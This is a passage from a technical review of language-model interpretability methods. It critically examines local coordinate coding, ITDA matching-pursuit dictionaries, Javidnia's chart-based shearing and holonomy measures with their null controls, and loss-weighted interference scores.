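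In practice, Yu and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of μ|γᵥ| ‖v − x‖² for each anchor. Ordinary sparse coding penalises weight on every atom equally, whereas this penalty increases with the anchor's distance from the point. They compared the two methods on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with 128 randomly chosen anchors and 500 labelled points. The typical error in f was 4.39 with sparse coding, which gave weight to anchors far from the point being described, and 0.50 with local coordinate coding. When the anchors were learned instead of chosen at random, the errors were 4.66 and 0.20 respectively.

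The difference nearly disappeared on images of handwritten digits. With 4,096 anchors, a linear classifier had an error rate of 2.02% using sparse codes and 1.90% using local codes. The sparse codes for these images were mostly local anyway. Yu and colleagues conclude that local codes are always sparse but the reverse doesn't always hold, so researchers have to check on the data whether a given set of sparse codes is local.

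Locality also requires many anchors. Yu and colleagues prove that the number needed depends on the dimension m of the surface, not the dimension of the surrounding space, but it can still grow as (1/ε)ᵐ, where ε is the anchor spacing. At that rate, halving the spacing on a 20-dimensional surface, roughly the dimension Mabrok estimated for small language models, multiplies the number of anchors by about a million.

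### Matching pursuit

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) applies stored points to language models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary whose atoms are activations from real prompts, each rescaled to length one. They compute the codes with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that adds one atom at a time:

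1. Set the residual r to the activation x.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom d whose inner product c is largest in absolute value.
3. Add c to the coefficient of d, and subtract cd from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Step 3 leaves the residual at right angles to d and reduces its squared length by c². The reconstruction error therefore never rises, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) notes. However, a later step can bring some of an earlier atom's direction back into the residual, so matching pursuit may have to pick the same atom again. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting all the coefficients by least squares after each pick. The residual is then at right angles to every atom picked so far, so no atom is picked twice (Tropp, 2004, *Greed is Good*). One listing of ITDA's training procedure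 names the orthogonal version, but the main text and the detailed listing of the solver describe plain matching pursuit.

The dictionary starts with some common activations. For each new activation, ITDA computes a code from the current dictionary and measures the squared error. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, ITDA adds the activation to the dictionary as a new atom. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstructions. ITDA then removes repeated atoms, because similar activations in one batch can all enter at once. Leask and colleagues suspect that the order of the training data could matter a great deal.

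This rule adds activations that the dictionary reconstructs badly, which are not necessarily the ones far from every atom. ITDA doesn't store an activation that a sum of distant atoms reconstructs well, so large parts of the cloud can be left without a nearby atom, whereas the theorem of Yu and colleagues relies on anchors that cover the whole surface.

### ITDA compared with SAEs

ITDA dictionaries take much less data and time to build than SAEs. Leask and colleagues used about 1.2 million tokens for dictionaries on two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs. On GPT-2 small, building an ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average, while training an SAE took two to eight hours. That makes ITDA 15 to 60 times faster, which is less than the paper's headline figure of a hundredfold speed-up. Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and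 405B on a single consumer GPU, when open SAEs existed only for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

To test ITDA's reconstructions, Leask and colleagues substituted them for a model's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On the Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than SAEs with a plain ReLU encoder but worse than newer top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs.

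Leask and colleagues tested interpretability by having a language model describe an atom from examples and then predict which other texts activate it. ITDA often scored about as well as ReLU SAEs, but worse than the best recent SAEs. Leask and colleagues advise strong caution with these comparisons because the benchmark was designed for SAEs. They don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

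Each ITDA atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. In a dictionary of 17,939 atoms for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, an atom stored from the word "surprising" responds to expressions of surprise. Another atom is labeled with the word "a" but responds most strongly to text about helping students with homework, the subject of its prompt. The label shows where an atom came from but not which aspect of the activation matters. Leask and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they may not be typical.

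### Comparing models by their stored prompts

The labels also make it possible to compare dictionaries from different models. Two models trained from different random starting points may have activations that differ by a rotation, which makes their atoms impossible to compare directly. But if both ITDA dictionaries come from the same text, one can compare which token positions they contain. Leask and colleagues do this with the Jaccard index, the number of positions in both dictionaries divided by the number in at least one.

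They tested it on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. The task is to match each layer of one copy to the corresponding layer of another by choosing the most similar layer. The table gives the share of correct matches. SVCCA and CKA are established measures that compare activations directly, while relative representations compare them through their similarity to a fixed set of inputs.

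| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA with Jaccard index | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ITDA barely outperforms relative representations on the small model but clearly outperforms them on the medium one. When Leask and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from all layers, the index was 0.56 to 0.59 between copies of the same model and 0.46 to 0.47 between the small and medium models. If the dictionaries are the same size, this means they share about 73% and 63% of their atoms, respectively.

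Those overlaps are hard to interpret without a null control. Unusual tokens might be difficult to reconstruct in any model, and early tokens are likely to enter every dictionary because there are few atoms to reconstruct them from. Running ITDA on models with random weights would show how much overlap arises without any learned structure. Dictionary size could also affect the index, which cannot exceed 0.5 if one dictionary is twice as large as the other. If size varies by layer in the same way in every copy, size alone could help match the layers. Cropping all dictionaries to one size would remove that effect.

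### Whether ITDA's codes are local

ITDA and local coordinate coding both describe a point by stored points, but ITDA's matching pursuit does not penalize distance. Its first pick is usually local because, among atoms of length one, the atom with the largest positive inner product is also the one at the smallest angle to the activation. Each later pick depends on the residual, which points in a different direction from the activation, so it need not be local.

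In the circle example, x is at 0° and the stored atoms are at 10°, −12° and 90°. Matching pursuit first picks the atom at 10°, with a coefficient of 0.985, leaving a residual of length 0.174 that points towards −80°. The residual's inner product is 0.065 with the atom at −12° and −0.171 with the atom at 90°. The second is larger in magnitude, so the algorithm next picks the atom at 90°, although it is far from x, and the remaining error is 0.030. Using the two near atoms with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would have left an error of 0.018. Atoms near x point in similar directions, so subtracting the first one's contribution leaves a residual that overlaps little with the others.

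Costa and colleagues observed something similar in an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. On images of handwritten digits, it learned dictionary atoms that were more strongly correlated than those of standard SAEs, but the atoms it combined for any one image were less correlated. We would expect this if matching pursuit avoids the neighbours of atoms it has already used, although these atoms were learned directions rather than stored points.

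ITDA's published codes for Llama 3.1 70B also look mixed. For a token in a patent about a camera system, the atoms with the four largest coefficients come from technical texts, the first about electronic imaging. The fifth comes from a text about pregnancy, and a later one from a study of how people walk as they age. For a token in a medical abstract about kidney arteries, the code includes atoms from a question about Python and an article about a Lego set. Their coefficients are 1.30 and 0.85, while the largest in the code is 5.07.

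Activations from texts on different subjects may still be close together. For example, the camera patent and the pregnancy text both contain the phrase "information on". If activations are sums of features, it would be reasonable to combine one atom for the subject with another for the phrase, even though neither is close to the activation as a whole. But each atom is a complete activation that also reflects the rest of its own context, so some later picks may only cancel unwanted parts of earlier ones.

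A direct test would measure the angle between each activation and the atoms in its code, then recompute the code using only the atoms nearest the activation. If the error barely changed, local codes would be available and matching pursuit would be failing to find them. Local codes may not always be available, however. If activations filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly instead of clumping, at most 1.7% of its volume could lie within half the ball's radius of one of the 17,939 atoms.

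### When atoms are nearly interchangeable

Suppose two atoms lie at 4° and −4°, so that their inner product is 0.99. For an activation at 0.1°, matching pursuit picks the first atom, with a coefficient of 0.998. If noise moves the activation to −0.1°, it picks the second, with the same coefficient. The activation has moved by only 0.0035, but the code has moved by 1.41. The reconstruction error is 0.068 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the switch. The two residuals differ by about 0.14, which can change later picks. For one particular dictionary in a low-dimensional space, *Adaptive greedy approximations* proves that matching pursuit is chaotic when the residual is rescaled after each step.

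Guarantees exist for dictionaries without such pairs. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. If an activation is an exact combination of m atoms, Gribonval and Vandergheynst (2004), in *On the exponential convergence of Matching Pursuits in quasi-incoherent dictionaries*, prove that matching pursuit picks only from those atoms as long as

m < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Leask and colleagues' example codes use 40 steps, and for a combination of 40 atoms the condition requires μ below 0.013. ITDA's dictionary almost certainly fails this condition, since the code for the camera patent alone includes four atoms from overlapping passages of another patent. Activations may also share a large common component, which ITDA's published procedure does not subtract. If that component makes up half of each activation's squared length, otherwise unrelated atoms have an inner product of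 about 0.5, and the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. Matching pursuit can still succeed where the guarantee fails.

Local coordinate coding has the same problem, because anchors close to the same point are also close to each other, which makes their weights badly conditioned. On the circle, an error of 0.01 along the line between the anchors shifts each weight by 0.03 when the anchors are at ±10°, and by 0.29 when they are at ±1°. Spacing the anchors more closely therefore improves the error bound but makes the code harder to interpret atom by atom.

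One remedy is to interpret similar atoms as a group. *Greedy Signal Space Methods for incoherence and beyond* (2013) proposes picking only atoms that are not highly correlated with those already chosen, then adding all atoms similar to the chosen ones. In the example with atoms at ±4°, picking either atom would lead to the same pair, so the small movement would no longer change which atoms the code contains.

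## Fitting a basis to each cluster and comparing neighbouring clusters

A local basis describes only the activations in its own cluster. To describe a whole layer, researchers need many clusters, and they need to know how to convert a position from one cluster's coordinates to a neighbouring cluster's. In geometric terms, a cluster together with its local basis is a chart, and a set of charts that covers all of the layer's activations is an atlas.

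Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, builds an atlas for a language model and measures how badly neighbouring charts fit together. The motivation is doubt that one dictionary can describe a whole layer, and mismatches between charts might show where it fails. (The same paper also learns a sparse dictionary inside each cluster, to measure interference.)

The procedure has six steps:

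1. Run Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. Store about 200,000 activations from layer 16, each with 3,072 entries.
2. Divide them into 128 clusters.
3. Run PCA on each cluster and keep the first 32 directions as its local basis.
4. Link each cluster to the 6 clusters with the nearest centres.
5. For each linked pair u and v, collect an overlap set, which contains the activations whose two nearest centres are those of u and v.
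6. Use the overlap set to fit a map from u's coordinates to v's, and compare it with a second map that depends only on the two bases.

Step 5 is meant to select activations near the border between two clusters, but its rule doesn't guarantee this. Even an activation at the centre of u has a second-nearest centre, so it belongs to some overlap set. With only two clusters, the overlap set would be the entire cloud.

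Javidnia requires at least 256 activations in an overlap set and uses at most 8,000. Step 4 links 580 pairs of clusters, but the procedure fits maps for only 192 of these borders. The largest connected group has 90 clusters and 173 borders. The main results cover this group and exclude the other 38 clusters.

### Mismatch across one border

Let the columns of B_u and B_v be the two local bases. An activation x in the overlap set has coordinates B_uᵀx in one chart and B_vᵀx in the other. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large entries, finds the 32 × 32 matrix T that best predicts the second set of coordinates from the first.

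T both turns and stretches. To keep only the turning, Javidnia takes its polar factor. If the singular value decomposition of T is UΣVᵀ, the polar factor is Q = UVᵀ, which is the orthogonal matrix closest to T. (An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.)

The second map, P, is the polar factor of B_vᵀB_u. It is the orthogonal matrix that best lines up the two bases, and computing it doesn't involve the overlap set at all. The shearing score of the border is the difference between the two maps,

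shearing = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k)

where k = 32 and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 if the maps agree and 1 if they are exactly opposite. If Q is turned relative to P by the same angle θ in every direction, the score is sin(θ/2). Two unrelated random rotations score about 0.71.

Across the 173 borders, the mean shearing is 0.20, which corresponds to a turn of about 23° in every direction. Shearing at individual borders ranges from 0.035 to 0.374.

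Javidnia also proves that high shearing implies a minimum average error. When Q and P translate the same overlap activations, the mean squared distance between the results is at least 4k times the squared shearing score, times the variance of the overlap set in its least variable direction. The measured errors exceeded this bound by a median factor of 7.8, but they could not have fallen below it, because the inequality holds for any data. The "error" is also only disagreement with P, and the theorem does not establish that P is the correct translation.

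### Mismatch around a loop

A mismatch at one border might only mean that the two charts use different coordinates, and redefining one chart's coordinates would fix it. Geometers test for a mismatch that this can't fix by going around a loop. Suppose a traveller carries an arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, along a quarter of the equator and back to the pole, never turning the arrow relative to the ground. The arrow comes back rotated by 90°, whereas on a flat plane it would come back unchanged. This rotation is called holonomy, and no choice of coordinates can remove it.

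In the language-model version, each border has a matrix g = PᵀQ, which is the identity if the two maps agree. Multiplying these matrices around a loop of clusters gives a matrix h, and the holonomy score is

holonomy = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

The loops come from a spanning tree, a set of 89 borders that connects all 90 clusters without forming a loop. Each of the remaining 84 borders closes exactly one loop when added to the tree. These 84 loops have a mean holonomy of 0.55 and a maximum of 0.84.

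This score can reach √2, although Javidnia states that it lies between 0 and 1, because ‖h − I‖ has a maximum of 2√k, reached when h reverses every direction. For a random rotation, ‖h − I‖ is typically √(2k), so the score is about 1. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, give the same two values for ‖h − I‖. A score of 0.55 is just over half the value for a random rotation and corresponds to a turn of about 46° in every direction.

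Javidnia repeated the analysis at other layers and on two other models of similar size:

| Model | Layer | Mean holonomy | Median shearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 0.668 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 0.578 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 0.430 | 0.162 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 0.554 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.607 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 0.588 | 0.225 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 0.690 | 0.239 |
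| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 0.546 | 0.173 |

In Llama, both scores are lowest at layer 12 and higher towards either end. Qwen has the highest holonomy, but differences in relative depth confound the comparison between models. Layer 16 is less than halfway through Qwen's 36 layers but about 60% of the way through Llama and Gemma, and scores vary as much across Llama's layers as they do between models.

### Holonomy may only add up the shearing

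The two scores rise and fall together in the table, with few exceptions. This is what one would expect if holonomy were simply the accumulation of unrelated mismatches. If a border has shearing D, the average cosine of its rotation angles is 1 − 2D². When successive rotations have unrelated orientations in a space of many dimensions, these averages multiply, so a loop of L borders has a holonomy of about

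√(1 − (1 − 2D²)ᴸ)

With D = 0.20, the formula gives 0.53 for a loop of four borders and 0.58 for five. Loops of about four to six borders would reproduce the mean holonomy in every row of the table. Javidnia doesn't report the loop lengths, but these are plausible.

If the lengths are about right, the holonomy score adds little to the shearing score. It would be more informative to compare each loop's measured holonomy with the value the formula predicts for its length. Mismatches with a common cause might cancel or reinforce one another around a loop, which would put the measured holonomy clearly below or above the prediction.

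The product itself is also flawed, because it treats u's coordinates and v's as if they were the same. Q maps u's coordinates to v's, and Pᵀ maps back, so the input and output of g = PᵀQ are both in u's coordinates, while those of the next border's matrix are in v's.

The result can then depend on an arbitrary choice in PCA, which determines each direction only up to its sign. Suppose a loop has three clusters with two directions each, and the matrices at its three borders are, in order, a rotation by 20°, a rotation by −20° and the identity. Their product is the identity, so the holonomy is zero. Reversing the sign of one basis direction in the second cluster leaves the activations and the subspaces unchanged. The first border's matrix doesn't change either, because the reversal affects P and Q equally and cancels. But the second border's matrix becomes a rotation by +20°, so the product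 is a rotation by 40° and the holonomy is 0.48.

Javidnia proves that holonomy does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the proof assumes that each border's matrix translates coordinates from one chart to the next, which Q does and PᵀQ doesn't. Multiplying only the Q matrices around the loop would make the result independent of coordinates again. An average over 84 loops might change little, since reversals would raise some scores and lower others, but the score of an individual loop is hard to interpret.

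### Small singular values

Taking the polar factor of T can magnify errors because it replaces every singular value with 1, so a direction that T shrinks almost to zero counts as much as one that it preserves. For example, if T is the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01, its polar factor is the identity. An error of −0.02 in the second entry changes it to −0.01, and the polar factor then reverses the second direction.

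In 32 dimensions, reversing a single direction produces a shearing score of 0.18, even if Q and P agree on the other 31. The mean score is 0.20, so one badly determined direction per border could account for most of it. Such directions are likely because the procedure keeps 32 PCA directions in every cluster, and in some clusters the 32nd and 33rd eigenvalues will be nearly equal, which makes the retained subspace unstable.

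A standard result in numerical analysis, which Javidnia cites, limits the damage. If the smallest singular value of T is at least s, and the error in T stretches no unit vector to more than s/2, then the polar factor changes by at most a constant times the size of the error divided by s. The paper therefore filters out borders whose smallest singular value is below a threshold:

| Threshold | Clusters | Borders | Loops | Mean holonomy |
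|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 173 | 84 | 0.554 |
| 0.0100 | 84 | 129 | 46 | 0.517 |
| 0.0125 | 73 | 106 | 34 | 0.517 |
| 0.0150 | 62 | 90 | 29 | 0.508 |
| 0.0200 | 59 | 75 | 17 | 0.456 |

Javidnia concludes that badly conditioned borders inflate the holonomy, but notes that 17 loops may not be representative. The filter does not improve the estimate at any border, so the fall from 0.554 to 0.456 comes entirely from scoring different loops. Noise may have inflated the higher figure, but a singular value can also be small because two clusters really extend in different directions, in which case the filter removes real mismatches along with the noise.

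The thresholds are also too low for the mathematical guarantee to be much use. At a threshold of 0.02, the guarantee holds only if the error in T is at most 0.01. Suppose the regression's residuals are half as large as its input coordinates. The typical error in a 32 × 32 map is then about 0.06 with 8,000 activations, the procedure's maximum, and about 0.35 with 256. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take more than 300,000 activations at a single border. Finally, the filter checks only T, but P is also a polar factor and is just as unstable when the two subspaces have a principal angle close to 90°, which makes a singular value of B_vᵀB_u close to zero.

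### What the robustness checks test

The paper reports many checks, and the scores hardly change in most of them:

| What changed | Mean holonomy | Median shearing |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, five values | 0.54–0.56 | 0.203–0.210 |
| Ridge penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.206 |
| Links per cluster: 4, 6 or 8 | 0.551–0.582 | 0.203–0.208 |
| 64, 128 or 256 clusters, with 16 or 32 directions | 0.537–0.576 | 0.186–0.245 |
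| Random directions in place of PCA directions | 1.002 | 0.644 |

**Tree residuals.** Before any of these, Javidnia checks an algebraic identity. If new coordinates are chosen cluster by cluster along the spanning tree, so that the matrix at every tree border becomes the identity matrix, then the matrix at each remaining border is the product around its loop. In the experiment, the leftover mismatch at tree borders was about 0.00002, and the two ways of computing each loop product agreed to about one part in ten million. Javidnia takes this as evidence that holonomy is not an artefact of coordinates. But the identity holds for any collection of orthogonal matrices, including random ones, so the check shows only that the code multiplies matrices correctly, not that the matrices are meaningful. The run with random directions also passes, with a leftover mismatch of the same size.

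The five seeds affect the PCA fits, the maps and the later sampling, while the activations and clusters stay the same. The results show that the calculation is reproducible once the clusters are fixed. The experiment doesn't measure how much a different k-means result would change the scores, and Javidnia acknowledges that it is not a full rerun.

A hundredfold change in the ridge penalty moves the mean holonomy only from 0.554125 to 0.554091. The penalty is added to a sum over all the activations in the overlap set, of which there are at least 256, so even a penalty of 0.1 has no more effect than adding 0.0004 to the mean square of each coordinate. All three settings are therefore close to ordinary least squares, and the sweep provides little evidence about whether stronger regularisation would matter.

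**Links and clusters.** Changing the number of links per cluster adds or removes borders and loops without moving any cluster. This test suggests that the averages don't depend on a few particular borders. The number of clusters has more effect on shearing. With k at 32, median shearing falls from 0.218 with 64 clusters to 0.193 with 256, which Javidnia attributes to each chart having a smaller region to cover. Holonomy changes little over the same range.

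The sweep over cluster counts can't distinguish curvature from other causes of holonomy. On a smooth curved surface, holonomy should shrink with the area of the loop, but adding clusters would make the loops only slightly smaller. In a 20-dimensional cloud, quadrupling the number of clusters would reduce their spacing by only about 7%. The anchors of local coordinate coding have the same problem.

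**Random directions.** This is the paper's null control. It keeps the activations, clusters and links but gives every cluster 32 random orthogonal directions. Mean holonomy rises to 1.002, the value for a random rotation, and median shearing rises to 0.644. (The highest holonomy in this run is 1.045, which is outside the paper's stated range.)

The control shows that the PCA bases of neighbouring clusters are much better aligned than random bases. This is easy to achieve, because two random 32-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with even their smallest principal angle typically near 78°. PCA bases fitted to two pieces of any elongated cloud would share many directions and have far less mismatch than random bases, whether or not the cloud was curved. The paper's argument depends on the mismatch that remains, and the control does not show how much of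 it a flat cloud would produce.

### Bias and an unexplained border

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. Javidnia repeatedly draws activations from an overlap set with replacement and recomputes the score. The paper reports results at several sample sizes for one border and one loop before filtering, and for one of each after filtering. Each figure below is an average over 200 draws.

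| Activations drawn | Filtered border, shearing | Unfiltered border, shearing | Filtered loop, holonomy | Unfiltered loop, holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.074 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.486 |
| 512 | 0.057 | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.448 |
| 1,024 | 0.047 | 0.701 | 0.527 | 0.447 |
| 2,000 | 0.041 | 0.707 | 0.527 | 0.446 |
| 4,000 (2,736 for the filtered border) | 0.040 | 0.701 | 0.530 | 0.445 |

For the filtered border, the standard deviation falls from 0.006 to 0.002, which Javidnia presents as evidence of stability. But the mean also falls by almost half, because noise in Q inflates shearing just as it inflates the angle between two fitted tangent planes. The five means fit the formula

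shearing² = 0.0012 + 1.08/n

to within about 2%, where n is the number of activations drawn. The second term is the contribution of sampling noise. The complete overlap set of 2,736 activations is also a sample and contains noise of its own. Subtracting that as well leaves a shearing of about 0.028, less than half the value at 256 activations.

With 256 activations, noise alone would give this border a score of about 0.065, so this bias is too small to explain the mean of 0.20. The bias could be larger at borders with small singular values, where polar factors are less stable. It also makes borders with small overlap sets look worse than borders with large ones. When Javidnia pooled bootstrap results from many borders and loops, all four averages were higher than the original ones. For shearing before filtering, the average rose from 0.20 to 0.240. But the pooled results use a selection of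 borders and loops, so bias may not be the only reason for the increase.

The unfiltered border scores close to 0.70 at every sample size, although the paper gives 0.374 as the maximum over all borders before filtering. Noise can't explain the discrepancy, because the score does not fall as the sample grows. The border may be one of the few that have a fitted map but are missing from the shearing statistics, which cover at most 183 of the 192 borders. Alternatively, the bootstrap may have paired a map with the wrong bases, which would be consistent with a score so close to 0.71, the score for two unrelated rotations. Javidnia does not comment on the discrepancy.

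The loop scores level off after 512 draws, but their standard deviations stay between 0.02 and 0.03. Sampling error should shrink by a factor of four when the sample grows sixteenfold. Javidnia attributes the remaining variation to the number of borders in a loop. That would explain a larger standard deviation, but not why it fails to shrink as the sample grows. Directions that switch sign from one draw to the next could keep it from shrinking.

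### Flat data can produce shearing

A more basic question is whether shearing requires any curvature at all. It doesn't, because the score depends only on the two bases and on the second moments of the overlap set, meaning the average products of pairs of coordinates. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over the overlap set. Without the ridge penalty, which is negligible here, the regression gives

T = B_vᵀ M B_u (B_uᵀ M B_u)⁻¹

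Splitting each activation into a part inside u's subspace and a part outside it turns this into

T = B_vᵀB_u + B_vᵀ(I − B_uB_uᵀ) M B_u (B_uᵀ M B_u)⁻¹

P is the polar factor of the first term alone. The second term measures how well the part inside u's subspace predicts what v's basis captures of the part outside it. If the second term is zero, Q equals P and the border has no shearing.

The second term vanishes if the two bases span the same subspace. It would also vanish if M were the covariance matrix of all of cluster u, because PCA directions are uncorrelated in the data used to fit them. But the overlap set contains only some of u's activations and some of v's, so directions that are uncorrelated across u can be correlated there. The published procedure also doesn't subtract the overlap set's mean, so a large mean would affect M too.

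For a small example, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be perpendicular directions, and let each cluster keep two:

- B_u = [e₁, e₂]
- B_v = [e₁, (e₂ + e₃)/√2]

Suppose the overlap set has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, a variance of 1 in each of the three directions, and a correlation of 0.6 between e₁ and e₃. There is no curved surface here, only an elongated cloud. B_vᵀB_u has 1 and 0.71 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so P is the identity. The regression map T is

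| | e₁ coordinate in u | e₂ coordinate in u |
|---|---|---|
| **First coordinate in v** | 1 | 0 |
| **Second coordinate in v** | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The entry of 0.42 appears because v's second direction contains some of e₃, which e₁ partly predicts. The polar factor of T is a rotation by 14°, and the shearing score is 0.12, more than half the mean for Llama. (Fitting the map from v to u instead gives 0.10, so the score also depends on which cluster the regression starts from.)

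Two clusters cut from the same Gaussian cloud can easily have different bases. K-means cuts the cloud with flat boundaries, and each cut reduces the variance in the direction perpendicular to it. Clusters with different boundaries therefore have different covariance matrices and leading directions, and sampling error adds to the differences.

A better null control would repeat every step, starting with k-means, on 200,000 points drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the full set of real activations. If these points also gave scores of about 0.20 and 0.55, the scores would reflect only how the procedure divides an elongated cloud. If the real scores were clearly higher, the excess would have to come from something a single Gaussian lacks, such as curvature or clumps of different shapes.

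Replacing each overlap set separately with Gaussian points that have the same second moments would not help as a control. With the bases unchanged, it would give the original shearing scores, apart from sampling error, whatever shape the real activations had.

### What the author claims, and related measurements

Javidnia acknowledges that any conclusion about mismatch depends on the choice of P, that some regions may need nonlinear maps, and that the experiments do not test other choices of P or any practical task. Javidnia also says that nonzero holonomy doesn't prove a topological twist like that of a Möbius strip, where no continuous choice of "up" works all the way around, however one bends or stretches the strip. A nonzero score shows only that these particular fitted maps fail to agree around a loop.

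Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, make the same disclaimer about their own measure. Working with small image classifiers, they moved an image around a small circle in input space, aligned the neighbouring activations at each step, and multiplied the resulting rotations. Their score divides by 2√p, where p is the number of dimensions, so it does lie between 0 and 1. Their theory also predicts that the score approaches zero as the circle shrinks.

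Their ablations show that the fitting procedure can easily create holonomy. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the score was about 6 × 10⁻⁷ when the two ends of each step shared one set of neighbours, and 0.22 when each end had its own set. Javidnia uses the same overlap activations on both sides of a border but fits the two bases to separate clusters, so a similar effect is possible.

The printed algorithm aligns each set of neighbours with an identical copy of itself, so the best rotation is always the identity. If the code does the same, the exact score is zero for every network, and the reported values are rounding error. Many of them are close to the numerical floor. In the supplement, a network without nonlinearities, which should have no holonomy, scores 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, while image classifiers trained in four different ways on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) score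 between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁷.

Changing the size of a loop directly tests for curvature, because the rotation around a small loop on a curved surface is proportional to the area inside it. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, ran this test on very small loops in Gemma 2 2B. Across eight loops, the rotation grew as the radius to a power between 1.99 and 2.01, which matches the power of 2 expected for area. Richards measured distances by how the next layer transforms the activations, so the result describes that transformation and not the shape of the cloud.

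Richards then compared planes through 390 activations, using an analysis fixed in advance. The hypothesis was that planes spanned by two active SAE features would have more holonomy than planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, but they had about 25% less. Richards matched the planes for how much of the activation lay within them, which addresses one obvious confounder, but leaves the cause of the difference open.

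Grant and Wang provide the most useful comparison for the missing control, because they also fit separate bases and multiply rotations around loops in language models. Each local basis has 8 directions and describes one sentence, and the loops connect either paraphrases of one fact or facts of the same type. Converted to Javidnia's scale, the average holonomy in four models was between 0.63 and 0.78, well below 1, so a comparison with random rotations would have suggested real structure.

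In a stricter null control, Grant and Wang shuffled which paraphrase belonged to which fact, among facts of the same type, and refitted everything. The scores fell only to 0.61–0.71, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model (p = 0.10–0.33). The scores also fell as they used more tokens per sentence, from 0.77–1.09 with two tokens to 0.55–0.70 with six. They attribute part of the measured holonomy to noise in the fits, which have fewer tokens than directions.

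## Learning a sparse dictionary inside each cluster

Shearing and holonomy describe how clusters fit together. Javidnia also measures interference within a cluster, where the atoms of a sparse dictionary may overlap too much. Some overlaps should matter more than others, because a few atoms may strongly affect the model's next prediction while others hardly affect it. The method therefore weights overlaps using the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

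Using the same model, layer and clusters as before, Javidnia applies five steps to each of 40 clusters:

1. Collect activations from the cluster, and compute the gradient of the loss at each one. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length gives the rate.
2. Learn a dictionary, usually of 256 atoms, and compute a sparse code for each activation.
3. Use the gradients to give each pair of atoms a weight.
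4. Multiply each pair's squared overlap by its weight, and add up the results to get the interference energy.
5. Compare the energy with a lower bound and with an index of how crowded the cluster is.

### Weighting pairs of atoms

Let g be the gradient at one activation, and let D be a matrix with one row for each atom. The vector Dg then has one entry for each atom, which is meant to give the change in the loss as that atom's coefficient grows. The gradient matrix is

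G = average of (Dg)(Dg)ᵀ

over the sampled activations. Its diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is large if the loss is sensitive to atom i. Gᵢⱼ is far from zero if the loss tends to respond to atoms i and j at the same activations, either consistently in the same direction or consistently in opposite directions. The weight of a pair is

Wᵢⱼ = |Gᵢⱼ| / √((Gᵢᵢ + ε)(Gⱼⱼ + ε))

where ε is a small positive constant. The absolute value prevents a pair with a negative entry from lowering the energy. If ε were zero, the weight would measure how closely the loss's responses to the two atoms vary together, from 0 to 1, regardless of how strong those responses are.

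A pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the interference energy. The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order.

### The jamming index

The index compares the number of atoms in use with the number of directions that affect the loss. For the directions, Javidnia uses an effective rank,

R = Tr(G)² / Tr(G²)

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tr(G) is also the sum of the eigenvalues of G, and Tr(G²) is the sum of their squares, so n equal eigenvalues give R = n. This is the participation ratio from the discussion of GPT-2's final layer, applied to gradients. It differs from the effective rank used earlier to judge covariance estimates. For the eigenvalues 1.00, 0.98 and 0.10, it gives 2.20 instead of 2.08.

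The participation count does the same for a sparse code z. It is ‖z‖₁²/‖z‖₂², the square of the sum of the absolute coefficients divided by the sum of their squares. For z = (3, 1, 0, 0), this is 16/10 = 1.6. Two atoms are active, but the count is less than 2 because one coefficient is much larger than the other.

The jamming index J is the average participation count in the cluster divided by the effective rank R. For example, an average count of 5 and an R of 10 give J = 0.5. Javidnia interprets a large J as a sign that the cluster uses more atoms than the model's predictions have room for.

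This comparison is loose because the count describes a single activation, while R describes the whole cluster. R is large when the loss gradients of different activations point in different directions, even if the loss at each activation is sensitive to only one direction.

### A lower bound on interference

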